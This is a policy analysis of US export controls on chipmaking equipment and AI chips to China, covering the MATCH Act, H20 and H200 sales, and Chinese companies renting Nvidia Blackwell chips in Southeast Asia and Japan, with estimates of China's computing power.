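The House Select Committee's figure for Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market, which rose from 25 to 35 percent in 2025, is uncertain. On the same day in January 2026, one Taiwanese newspaper published the 35 percent figure and another outlet reported that the share had passed 50 percent. The share differs depending on whether it is measured in machines or in money, and leaving out lithography machines makes Chinese suppliers look much stronger.

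The largest supplier is Naura, whose products include etching and deposition machines. According to its annual accounts, its revenue rose from 14.7 billion yuan in 2022 to 29.8 billion in 2024. Revenue at AMEC, which specialises in etching, rose from 4.7 billion to 9.1 billion over the same period. Naura and two other suppliers, Piotech and ACM Research, now have machines on more advanced lines at SMIC, YMTC and Hua Hong. One report that the committee cites describes TSMC testing an AMEC machine for 5 nm etching.

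ChinaTalk thinks Chinese etching and deposition machines are at or near the standard required for advanced chips. They may process fewer wafers an hour, and their makers could not quickly build enough to replace all of Tokyo Electron's machines. The House Select Committee, however, says Chinese suppliers still trail in most of the equipment categories needed for the best chips. ChinaTalk sees the largest gap in the machines that print circuit patterns onto wafers, and thinks advanced chipmaking in China might halt for some years if its ASML machines stopped working.

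Some equipment controls are therefore weakening faster than others. A ban on etching machines would delay Chinese factories and reduce their output, but the effect would shrink each year. China would still find it very difficult to get around a ban on printing machines and their parts.

### The MATCH Act

Congress may now close several of these gaps. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would turn much of the existing policy into law and press allies to adopt it. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Washington state, introduced the bill in April 2026 with cosponsors from both parties, as his office announced in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026).

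The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), the version he offered for the committee vote that month, would first require a review. Within 90 days of enactment, the Commerce and State departments would have to list the "chokepoint" machines and components that China and other countries of concern cannot yet make both in large numbers and to the market leader's standard. The list would automatically include everything the US or an ally already withholds from the whole of China, as well as immersion DUV machines, even those below today's threshold.

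| | Current rules | MATCH Act, April 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| DUV machines | US countrywide control covers only the more advanced immersion machines | Countrywide control covers older immersion machines too |
| Servicing in advanced Chinese fabs | American companies may not do it; Dutch and Japanese companies may | Everyone needs a licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Exports from the Netherlands and Japan | Exempt from the broadest US rules | Exempt only if their own controls have the same effect |
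| Existing foreign-owned fabs in China | BIS decides how to treat them | Exempt from the countrywide controls |

The definition of servicing covers repairs, remote help, software updates, training and advice on maintenance. The restrictions on fabs would apply to any Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, so they would cover Huali's new line once American officials established that it was making such chips. They would also apply to SMIC, CXMT and YMTC by reference to an earlier law. Chinese toolmakers' factories would be covered too, so Naura and AMEC would lose access to foreign components for their machines.

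Allies would have 240 days to adopt equivalent controls, up from 150 in the bill Baumgartner introduced, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The Commerce Department could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days. After that, it would have to impose American controls on the allies' exports. The legal basis would be any American technology in the machines, however little, including chips made with American equipment. BIS already claimed this authority in December 2024 but exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands.

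ChinaTalk describes the Act as nearly permanent because no president could loosen the controls alone. But the April text would expire after five years, and the administration would still decide how strictly to enforce it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act on 22 April. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said that without these machines China "can't make their own chips", and probably would not be able to for years (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). This is an exaggeration because China already has plenty of machines. In July lawmakers moved the Act and two other export control measures into the annual defence bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) called this a new escalation in the technology rivalry.

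The MATCH Act's prospects changed quickly in early December. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said it was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. But *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December and that the House could vote on it that week. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the Act was in the House's final version and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The Act was not yet law at that point, and its final terms may differ from those of April.

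A chip scandal gave the bill its momentum. Lawmakers had just asked Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia has rehired as chief executive, whether he had knowingly helped divert chips to China. In 2025, Nvidia had led a successful effort to remove the GAIN AI Act, a chip measure, from the same annual bill.

### The case against tighter limits

ASML argues that a blockade would speed up the development of Chinese equipment and so defeat its own purpose, as the Chinese technology site 快科技 reported in *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). A fab that cannot buy from ASML or Tokyo Electron will buy from a Chinese company. That company then has more money for research and learns from seeing its machines in use. The foreign supplier, meanwhile, has less to spend on staying ahead.

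If the $38 billion of foreign sales in 2024 was 75 percent of the Chinese market, the whole market was worth about $51 billion. In a market of that size, the rise in the domestic share from 25 to 35 percent would be worth about $5 billion a year to Chinese toolmakers, which is a lot for companies of their size.

It is not clear that the controls caused the growth of Chinese equipment makers. Naura and AMEC roughly doubled their revenue between 2022 and 2024, when Chinese fabs were also buying foreign machines in record quantities. Beijing subsidises Chinese equipment and tells fabs to buy it, and would probably do so even if foreign machines were freely available. But the threat of further controls makes fabs more willing to comply, since a fab that relies on a foreign supplier could later lose that supplier's support.

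The pattern across types of machine also fits ASML's argument poorly. China has had no EUV machines, which should have given its engineers the strongest incentive to build their own, yet it still has only a prototype. Its toolmakers have done best in etching and deposition, where foreign competitors could sell to most Chinese customers. The comparison shows that a ban can last a long time before a substitute appears, but not that bans slow substitution, because printing is much harder than etching.

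The MATCH Act is partly a response to ASML. It would cut Chinese toolmakers off from foreign components, making it harder for them to fill the orders that foreign companies lose. Under its definition of a chokepoint, only machines that China can't yet match could be added to the list. But the minimum list would stay in place even after Chinese machines caught up, and the controls would then mostly reduce foreign companies' sales.

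Allied governments object mainly to the US deciding what their companies can sell. The Dutch government told Politico that the Act's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Its trade minister, Sjoerdsma, travelled to Washington in December to try to stop the Act. The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. Allies could also lose sales, up to $9 billion for ASML alone, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

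The US has pushed its allies too far before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. According to ChinaTalk, the MATCH Act is less likely to end that way. The US has been negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese for years, and the Act threatens particular companies but not the allies' energy supply. American toolmakers also have reason to complain, since they have given up servicing income that their foreign competitors still earn.

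China might also retaliate, and could use its rare earths to do so. ChinaTalk suggests that the Trump administration could avoid some of the reaction by blaming Congress, but Beijing may not care which branch of government was responsible.

### Equipment controls with rental left open

The proposal to restrict Chinese fabs while renting out chips assumes that the US can keep tight controls on chipmaking equipment. Between 2022 and 2024, the US tightly controlled sales of EUV and some other advanced machines, but it allowed most other equipment to be sold to any buyer that seemed harmless. Chinese companies could therefore rent American chips while Chinese fabs bought machines to make replacements for those chips.

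Even if the MATCH Act passes, the fabs will have time to prepare. If the president signed it on 31 December 2026 with the April deadlines, allies would have until late August 2027, or late October with the extension. At the 2024 rate, China would spend about $31 billion on foreign equipment and services in the 300 days to late October, and it might well buy faster before a deadline. Under the April text, officials would have to take steps against stockpiling if they extended the deadline.

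After that, the US would have little influence over the machines already in China except through parts and servicing. The servicing rule is therefore more important for the next few years than the ban on new sales, and its effect is also the hardest to predict. If the fabs could keep their machines running with local engineers and copied parts, equipment controls would limit how fast Chinese output grew but not reduce it.

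The leaks affect the argument for rental in two ways. They make a cut-off from American chips less damaging, because China will have more of its own by then. But they also let Chinese fabs use extra orders to expand, so allowing rental might slow them more than it would under tight equipment controls. This second effect is probably small while HBM is the bottleneck, and it would grow as CXMT expanded. Putting CXMT under strict equipment controls would therefore help the strategy more than most other changes, at least until 2028.

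Letting Chinese companies keep renting US chips would not make it much easier to win allied cooperation on equipment. The governments that matter for equipment are the Dutch and Japanese, while those that object most to controls on data centres are likely to be the ones that host them, such as Malaysia's. Allowing Chinese companies to rent chips in Johor would not help a Dutch minister who wants to protect ASML.

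The US has also reversed the order Heim recommended, which was to lift the controls on machines last. It approved sales of the H200 and then restricted rental while much of China could still buy older DUV machines and Dutch and Japanese engineers were still servicing China's advanced fabs. None of the three measures in the defence bill would reopen rental. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series for at least 18 months. If the bill passes, the US will be moving towards ending both chip sales and rental after China has already installed the machines it bought between 2022 and 2024.

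## What happened when US chips were banned and then sold again

Advocates of selling or renting American chips to Chinese firms expect those chips to take business from Huawei. Changes in US policy since 2025 offer a rough test. Washington stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, allowed them again, and then allowed sales of the much stronger H200. But Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and restricted imports of the H200, so Huawei never faced the competition that the US decisions would have allowed.

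### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia introduced the H20 in late 2023 to stay within the US limits. The chip has too little processing power to train large models well, but its fast memory suits inference, which means running a finished model. On 9 April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. Rhodium Group notes that the US raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent the same day, shortly after China imposed export controls on seven rare earths.

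On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Lutnick suggested this was a concession in return for rare earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate after trade talks in London there would be no such exchange. The deal to give the government 15 percent of the revenue followed in August. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* raises the question of whether the government has legal authority to take a share of licensed sales.

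The administration hoped that the H20 would keep Chinese developers away from Huawei. Rhodium calls this approach a "sliding scale", because Washington would allow better American chips as Chinese ones improved. Rhodium expected the H20 to find buyers easily at first, but thought that those buyers would continue to support Huawei as a hedge. It also saw a problem with the incentives, because Chinese companies have an extra reason to help Huawei if Huawei's progress leads Washington to relax its limits.

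Beijing intervened before sales could recover. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia at the end of July over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. Moolenaar was not persuaded by the security concerns, and in a letter to Lutnick on 25 August, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), he predicted that nothing made in China would be able to replace American chips any time soon. Yet Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended in April to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October. The April figure may include stockpiling by companies that expected a ban, but that can hardly explain such a large drop.

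The US halt was too short to show much about how Huawei responded. It lasted about 14 weeks, and Epoch AI assumes that turning a memory wafer into a finished chip takes five months. Any extra Ascend chips that Huawei started making because of the halt would have been finished after Washington lifted it.

### The terms for the H200

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Moolenaar (2025) objected that China might get "potentially millions of chips" generations ahead of its own.

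The BIS rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 covers chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from them. For each chip, it can ship to China and Macau at most half the amount it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test every shipment.

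The rule covers only exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips for China have to enter the US first, where the government collects a 25 percent tariff on them. Chips for use in American data centres are exempt.

BIS also attached conditions on remote access, ten months before its rule on offshore rentals. A Chinese cloud provider that buys H200s must check its customers and keep out prohibited users, such as companies on the Entity List. The exporter must tell BIS about any intended remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. Fenwick's *BIS Opens the Door to Increasing AI Chip Exports to China* (2026) adds that buyers and their cloud customers may not pass models trained on the chips to anyone BIS has not been told about. These terms resemble the ones that advocates of rental want American providers to impose, except that a Chinese company would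 have the chips and do most of the checking.

The two law firms disagreed about who could buy under the rule. Fenwick thought BIS would still normally refuse any company headquartered in China, while Morgan Lewis thought it would normally refuse only Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. BIS later approved sales to Alibaba and Tencent, which fits Morgan Lewis's reading better. On that reading, Alibaba had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

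### Where the H200s went

Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS received requests to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

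Few of the chips arrived. Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The next month, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had each received about 10,000. Beijing wanted the two companies to keep the rest of their allowance outside the mainland to help Chinese chipmakers.

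Even small deliveries can matter to an individual developer. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, about a fifth of the number of H200s that ByteDance received. This gives some support to FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious* (2026), which warned about the risk of limited sales. But 10,000 chips per company would do little to reduce China's demand for Huawei's chips.

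Chinese regulators told companies that they could send H200s to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so this complied with both governments' rules. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that Hong Kong doesn't have enough electricity to run them. An H200 uses up to 700 watts, so 600,000 would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting cooling.

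On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping H200s and other chips of the same generation to China. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October. If those sales had included all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, each would have cost only $4,000, far below any plausible price, so most of the stockpile can't have come from that quarter's recorded sales.

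### Did companies buy fewer Chinese chips?

Sales of Chinese chips appear to have risen throughout these changes. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to nearly double in 2026, and Huawei said in September that it could not meet demand. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) argued in August that the H200 had come too late because Chinese chips had already cornered the market.

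But Chinese companies still wanted American chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times its price a year earlier. They wanted more than 20 million yuan for servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which BIS does not allow in China. Domestic chips may have dominated sales mostly because companies could get them.

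The RTX Pro 5500, a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with US export rules, could provide a better test than the H200. By October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of them, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make half that many Ascend chips in 2026. If the cards arrive, they could take over a lot of inference work, which Beijing wants companies to do on Chinese chips. Orders are weaker evidence than deliveries, though, because buyers who fear a shortage may order more than they need.

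Huawei's sales are a poor measure of demand because it can't make enough chips to meet it. Suppose Chinese companies want 2.5 million Ascends in a year and Huawei can make only 1.5 million. If imports of American chips reduced demand by 600,000, companies would still want 1.9 million, and Huawei would still sell all 1.5 million. The waiting list would be shorter and Huawei might have to charge less, but it would not sell fewer chips until American chips had replaced more than a million Ascends. Huawei's sales could therefore rise whether imports reduced demand for its chips a lot or not at all.

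Stockpiling also makes the comparison less clear. Companies that expect a ban buy chips in advance and can use them for a while afterwards, which delays any switch to Huawei. Huawei itself stockpiled foreign memory and processor dies, so part of its output after the bans depended on that stock.

The most serious confounding factor is that the Chinese government held down purchases both times Washington relaxed its controls, so nobody knows how many US chips Chinese companies would have bought if they had been free to choose. In July, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, but should give priority to Chinese chips for inference, according to The Information.

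Beijing's caution is some evidence that American chips weaken demand for Chinese ones. Chinese officials know more than outsiders about what companies order, and they evidently thought large imports would hurt domestic chipmakers. But Washington cannot count on sales to hold Huawei back, because Beijing can limit imports to what Huawei can withstand.

### A statistical study of developers

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examines how Chinese developers responded to US restrictions. It uses data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and can "fork" a project, which means making a copy to modify or build on. The paper compares weekly forks of large language model software projects before and after major US policy events, for projects associated with China and with the United States.

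Forks rose by 0.143 per project per week in the Chinese group and by 0.012 in the American group. The difference of 0.131 is roughly one extra fork per project every eight weeks. The gap was widest around export controls that directly limited access to advanced computing power. After the October 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that use less computing power, such as compressing models.

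Comparing the two groups removes the effects of trends that influenced both equally, such as the worldwide excitement about AI, but not of events that mattered more in China, such as the release of a popular Chinese model around the same time. Jin and colleagues therefore describe the pattern as an association.

Forking a project is free and requires no AI chip, so the study cannot show whether companies bought more from Huawei. Its patent data cover which AI models appear in US patents, so they cannot show whether Chinese firms invented more chip technology either. The results do suggest that developers can also respond to a shortage of American chips by getting more out of the chips they have.

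A more direct study could compare the Chinese chip orders of companies that received H200s with those of companies that did not. The effect of the H200s would still be hard to isolate. The US reportedly approved ten buyers, and Beijing decided which of them could import chips and how many. If both governments favoured the largest AI developers, those companies would probably have bought more chips of every kind anyway.

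### Tying sales to what China can make

Several proposals would replace the January rule's limits, which depend on American sales, with limits that depend on Chinese capacity. In his August 2025 letter, Moolenaar suggested a "rolling technical threshold" that would let American companies sell chips no more than marginally better than the best chip China makes in commercial quantities. BIS would compare the chips' processing power, performance density, connection speed and memory bandwidth. His proposal would also limit China's total computing power to a tenth of America's. The SCALE Act takes a similar approach.

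Phillips-Robins and Tan would let American companies sell chips that match the latest widely available Chinese chip. They would also keep American computing power at around 8 or 9 times China's. The H200 would fail their quality test because it has about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C.

It is not obvious which Chinese chip should set the limit. If BIS used Huawei's newer 950DT instead of the 910C, the limit on processing power would be a third lower, but the limit on memory bandwidth would be higher. If BIS used the 910C, it would have to decide whether a chip with many Taiwanese dies and Korean memory counts as one China can make.

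A limit on the ratio is easier to write down:

Exports allowed = US total ÷ target ratio − China's total

In the earlier illustration, the United States has computing power equal to 16 million H100s and China has 1.6 million. An H200 counts as one H100 here because the two have the same TPP. A 10 to 1 limit would allow no exports, a 9 to 1 limit about 180,000 H200s, and an 8 to 1 limit 400,000. The table shows what larger shipments would do if nothing else changed.

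| H200s sent to China | Resulting ratio |
|---|---|
| 200,000 (reported upper limit on Beijing's approvals) | 8.9 to 1 |
| 600,000 (the stock in Hong Kong) | 7.3 to 1 |
| 879,000 (BIS approvals up to May 2026, treating all the chips as H200s) | 6.5 to 1 |
| 2 million (the most that Phillips-Robins and Tan think the January rule could allow) | 4.4 to 1 |

Beijing's reported limit would have kept the ratio within the range that Phillips-Robins and Tan recommend, while the American cap could have cut it by more than half. As American companies build more data centres, the same ratio would allow more exports. If the US total rose to 30 million and China's own supply brought its total to 2.5 million, even the 10 to 1 rule would allow exports of 500,000.

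The number of chips that could be exported depends heavily on estimates of China's computing power. With an American total equivalent to 16 million H200s, a 9 to 1 rule would allow no exports if the true ratio is 9, the bottom of Phillips-Robins and Tan's range, but about 440,000 H200s if it is 12, the top. They are wary of Moolenaar's idea of having intelligence agencies estimate the ratio once a year, because a mistake would affect a year of orders and the chips would remain in use for several more years. They suggest a stricter ratio if the main worry is helping China too much, and a looser one if the main worry is American companies losing sales.

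These proposals would do more to limit the damage from exports than to hold back Huawei. Rhodium's objection to a sliding scale applies to them too, since each improvement in Chinese chips would let Chinese companies buy better American ones. Beijing would also have less reason to allow imports of a chip that was no better than Huawei's. The orders for the RTX Pro 5500 suggest that companies would still want such chips, at least while Huawei cannot make enough.

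### From sales to rental

Renting chips to Chinese companies could still work even though H200s did not reach the mainland in large numbers, because Beijing can't stop a chip at the border if it is rented in Malaysia and never enters China. When officials told companies to keep H200s outside the mainland, they were trying to protect Chinese chipmakers' home market, and they seemed less worried about Chinese companies owning American chips elsewhere.

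In his August 2025 letter, Moolenaar supported letting American cloud companies rent Chinese customers any chip those customers could legally buy, which he thought would help keep them dependent on American technology. The providers would keep records of each job and turn away military users and anyone trying to train a frontier model. His limit on China's total computing power counted chips made in China or sold there, but not rented ones.

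Rental could reduce demand for Chinese chips more than sales have, because Beijing has less direct control over it. The size of the effect would depend on what companies used the rented chips for. Renting for training would take relatively little business from Huawei, since DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Huawei's chips and Beijing was already prepared to let in some H200s for training. If companies rented chips for inference, Chinese chipmakers would lose the customers Beijing most wants them to have, and Beijing could then tell companies to stop or use its data security rules to keep the work in China.

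## How Chinese firms have used rented US chips abroad

While the US and Chinese governments argued over which Nvidia chips could enter China, Chinese companies were renting better ones abroad. Several have reportedly used or reserved Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US does not allow in China and which are a generation newer than the H200. Nearly all the public evidence on these rentals comes from newspaper investigations. In most cases reporters have documented, an Asian company rented out the chips, whereas advocates of allowing rentals had American cloud companies in mind.

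### The documented deals

INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health, rents about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Jakarta. The deal is one of the smallest of its kind and the best documented. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarises the *Wall Street Journal*'s investigation of how the chips got there. Nvidia sold them to Aivres, an American company that builds AI servers. Aivres found INF Tech as the customer, then sold 32 racks of 72 chips each to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Representatives of Fudan University, where INF Tech's founder heads an AI institute, attended the negotiations. INF Tech told the newspaper that it does no military research and complies with US export controls.

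The chips were in Jakarta, and INF Tech used them over a network, which is why lawyers considered the deal legal. Some coverage confused this with smuggling, including PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation*, which reported that the chips had "made their way to China".

Tencent's deal is much larger, but the evidence for it is less direct. In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Datasection, a Japanese company, had signed contracts worth more than $1.2 billion with one large customer, which people familiar with the matter identified as Tencent. Tan and others say the deal covers 15,000 Blackwell B200 chips. But the customer would get only "a significant portion" of Datasection's 15,000 chips, according to the *Financial Times* passage in Wccftech's *Tencent gains access to Nvidia Blackwell AI chips*. When asked about Tencent, Datasection's chief executive said, "I don't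 say yes; I don't say no" (Asianet News' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*).

Datasection's accounts support the scale of the deal but don't identify the customer. Nearly all its AI revenue in the year to March 2026, 30.5 billion yen, came through an intermediary called NauNau Japan, according to w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026). Datasection describes the customer behind NauNau as one of the world's largest cloud providers. That description fits Tencent, but also a few other companies. By May 2026 Datasection was running 20,180 chips in Japan, Australia and Thailand.

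The largest reported plan, by number of chips, is ByteDance's work with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Aolani would own and run the cluster. The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion "if the plan goes through", according to The Standard's *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*. Aolani was then operating with about $100 million worth of hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reported that Nvidia said the arrangement was legal as long as Aolani built the cluster in compliance with US export controls. The House Select Committee on the CCP wrote as if the installation was already under way, but it is unclear how many of the chips Aolani has received.

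People with direct knowledge told the *Financial Times* that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and other countries. According to TechSpot, they described a steady shift abroad since April 2025, when Washington stopped sales of the H20 chip. The evidence on Alibaba does not include how many chips it used.

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, seems to have combined rented chips with smuggled ones. Michael Kratsios of the White House said that it had bought servers with GB300s, an advanced Blackwell product, and also used GB300s in Thailand. *The Information*'s sources said that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Blackwells in the data centres of two Chinese companies. Neither company had enough, so Moonshot had to link eight-chip servers across several sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot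 AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. How much the chips in Thailand contributed to K3 is unknown.

### Estimates of the total

The INF Tech, Tencent and ByteDance deals add up to about 53,000 Blackwells if Tencent gets all 15,000 of Datasection's chips and Aolani completes its cluster. A B200 has roughly 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so these chips would be equivalent to about 133,000 H100s.

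Estimates of everything that Chinese companies rent are several times higher. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria's median estimate is the equivalent of 1.03 million H100s, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. He used tender documents and press reports to give each known project a range of possible sizes, and added a multiplier for undiscovered clusters. He then ran a simulation that drew a value from each range 200,000 times. The three deals account for about 13 percent of his median. His biggest uncertainty is ByteDance's cluster with the American company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia.

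Zakaria also estimated the other sources of China's computing power.

| Source | H100 equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 32% |
| Legally imported chips | 460,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% |

On these figures, renting gives Chinese companies more computing power than any other source, and more than twice as much as smuggling. This ranking is uncertain because, with the other sources unchanged, rented chips would supply about 25 percent of the total at the low end of Zakaria's range and 50 percent at the high end.

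In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, Cassia King thinks the real number of rented chips is probably close to her lower estimate of 670,000. That figure also depends on press reports, so it is only partly independent of Zakaria's.

In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino used a second method, working backwards from what Chinese companies do with AI. He estimated that serving users keeps the equivalent of 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. Assuming that chips assigned to this work are busy 55 percent of the time, China would need about 431,000 of them, plus another 128,000 for training. He then assumed that only a fifth of all China's chips are working at any moment, because the rest are in transit, in reserve or idle between jobs. This gave a total equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, almost the same as Zakaria's.

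The agreement between Corvino's estimate and Zakaria's count is weak evidence about rental. Corvino considered it plausible that 10 to 30 percent of the chips were at work, which puts the total between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. At 31 percent, the total would be 1.8 million, which equals Zakaria's count without any rented chips.

### What a rented cluster can train

The number of operations that a cluster can put into training a model is:

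Operations = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

A B200 can perform at most about 2.25 quadrillion (2.25 × 10^15) operations a second with 16-bit numbers. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so suppose that they reach 40 percent of the maximum. Over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, Aolani's planned cluster would perform:

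36,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10^6 ≈ 2.5 × 10^26 operations

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, provides a useful comparison because the company disclosed how much computing it took: 2.788 million hours on H800 chips. An H800 performs about 0.99 quadrillion operations a second, so at the same utilisation the run took about 4 × 10^24 operations. (Corvino suspects that DeepSeek left some computing out and adds 50 percent.)

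The largest American developers have far more computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's data centres have the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical training run in which OpenAI used a tenth of that.

| Cluster, running for 90 days | Operations | Compared with DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwells | 1.6 × 10^25 | 4 times |
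| All 15,000 of Datasection's Blackwells | 1.0 × 10^26 | 26 times |
| Aolani's planned 36,000 B200s | 2.5 × 10^26 | 63 times |
| A tenth of OpenAI's computing power | 5.2 × 10^26 | 130 times |

Leading developers no longer publish the size of their training runs, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10^25 operations and xAI's Grok 4 (2025) about 5 × 10^26. Aolani's cluster could perform as many operations as Grok 4 took in about six months, while INF Tech's would need more than seven years. The best models of late 2026 may have taken more computing than Grok 4, in which case either cluster would need longer to match them.

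Tan writes that INF Tech's chips are enough to fine-tune frontier models but "orders of magnitude" too few to train new ones. That is fair for the frontier models of 2026, but INF Tech could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run on the same chips in about three weeks. Even with a small rental, then, a firm can train a model that would have been close to the frontier two years earlier.

These figures overstate what a renter can achieve, because they assume that the whole cluster works on a single training run. Developers also use a lot of computing power for experiments, failed runs and later rounds of training. Clusters in different countries cannot easily work as one, because chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly. Even if Chinese companies rent the equivalent of a million H100s, no single developer could use them all for one model.

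Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centres. This is hard to reconcile with the reports about Alibaba and ByteDance. Training needs fast connections inside the cluster, but the developer in China mostly needs to deliver the training data and collect the finished model, and can even carry them in person. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Malaysian government said it was checking (Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025)).

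### Chinese chips at home

Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad also use Chinese chips at home. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, they train their most advanced models on the American chips and use the Chinese ones largely for less demanding inference.

Alibaba rents Nvidia chips for training, but its chip division, T-Head, has also sold about 470,000 AI chips of its own, by ChinaTalk's estimate. Those chips are weak, equivalent in total to only about 70,000 H100s. In 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia on paper as the largest source of AI computing power inside China, according to Epoch AI. The main reason was the interruption in sales of Nvidia's H20 chip.

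In November 2025, Beijing was pushing foreign chips out of data centres at home while INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was using newer ones in Jakarta. On 5 November, Reuters reported that Beijing had banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres (The Jakarta Post's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say* (2025)). On 13 November, The Wire China's *The Daily Roundup* (2025) listed the *Wall Street Journal*'s article about INF Tech alongside one about new AI chips from Baidu.

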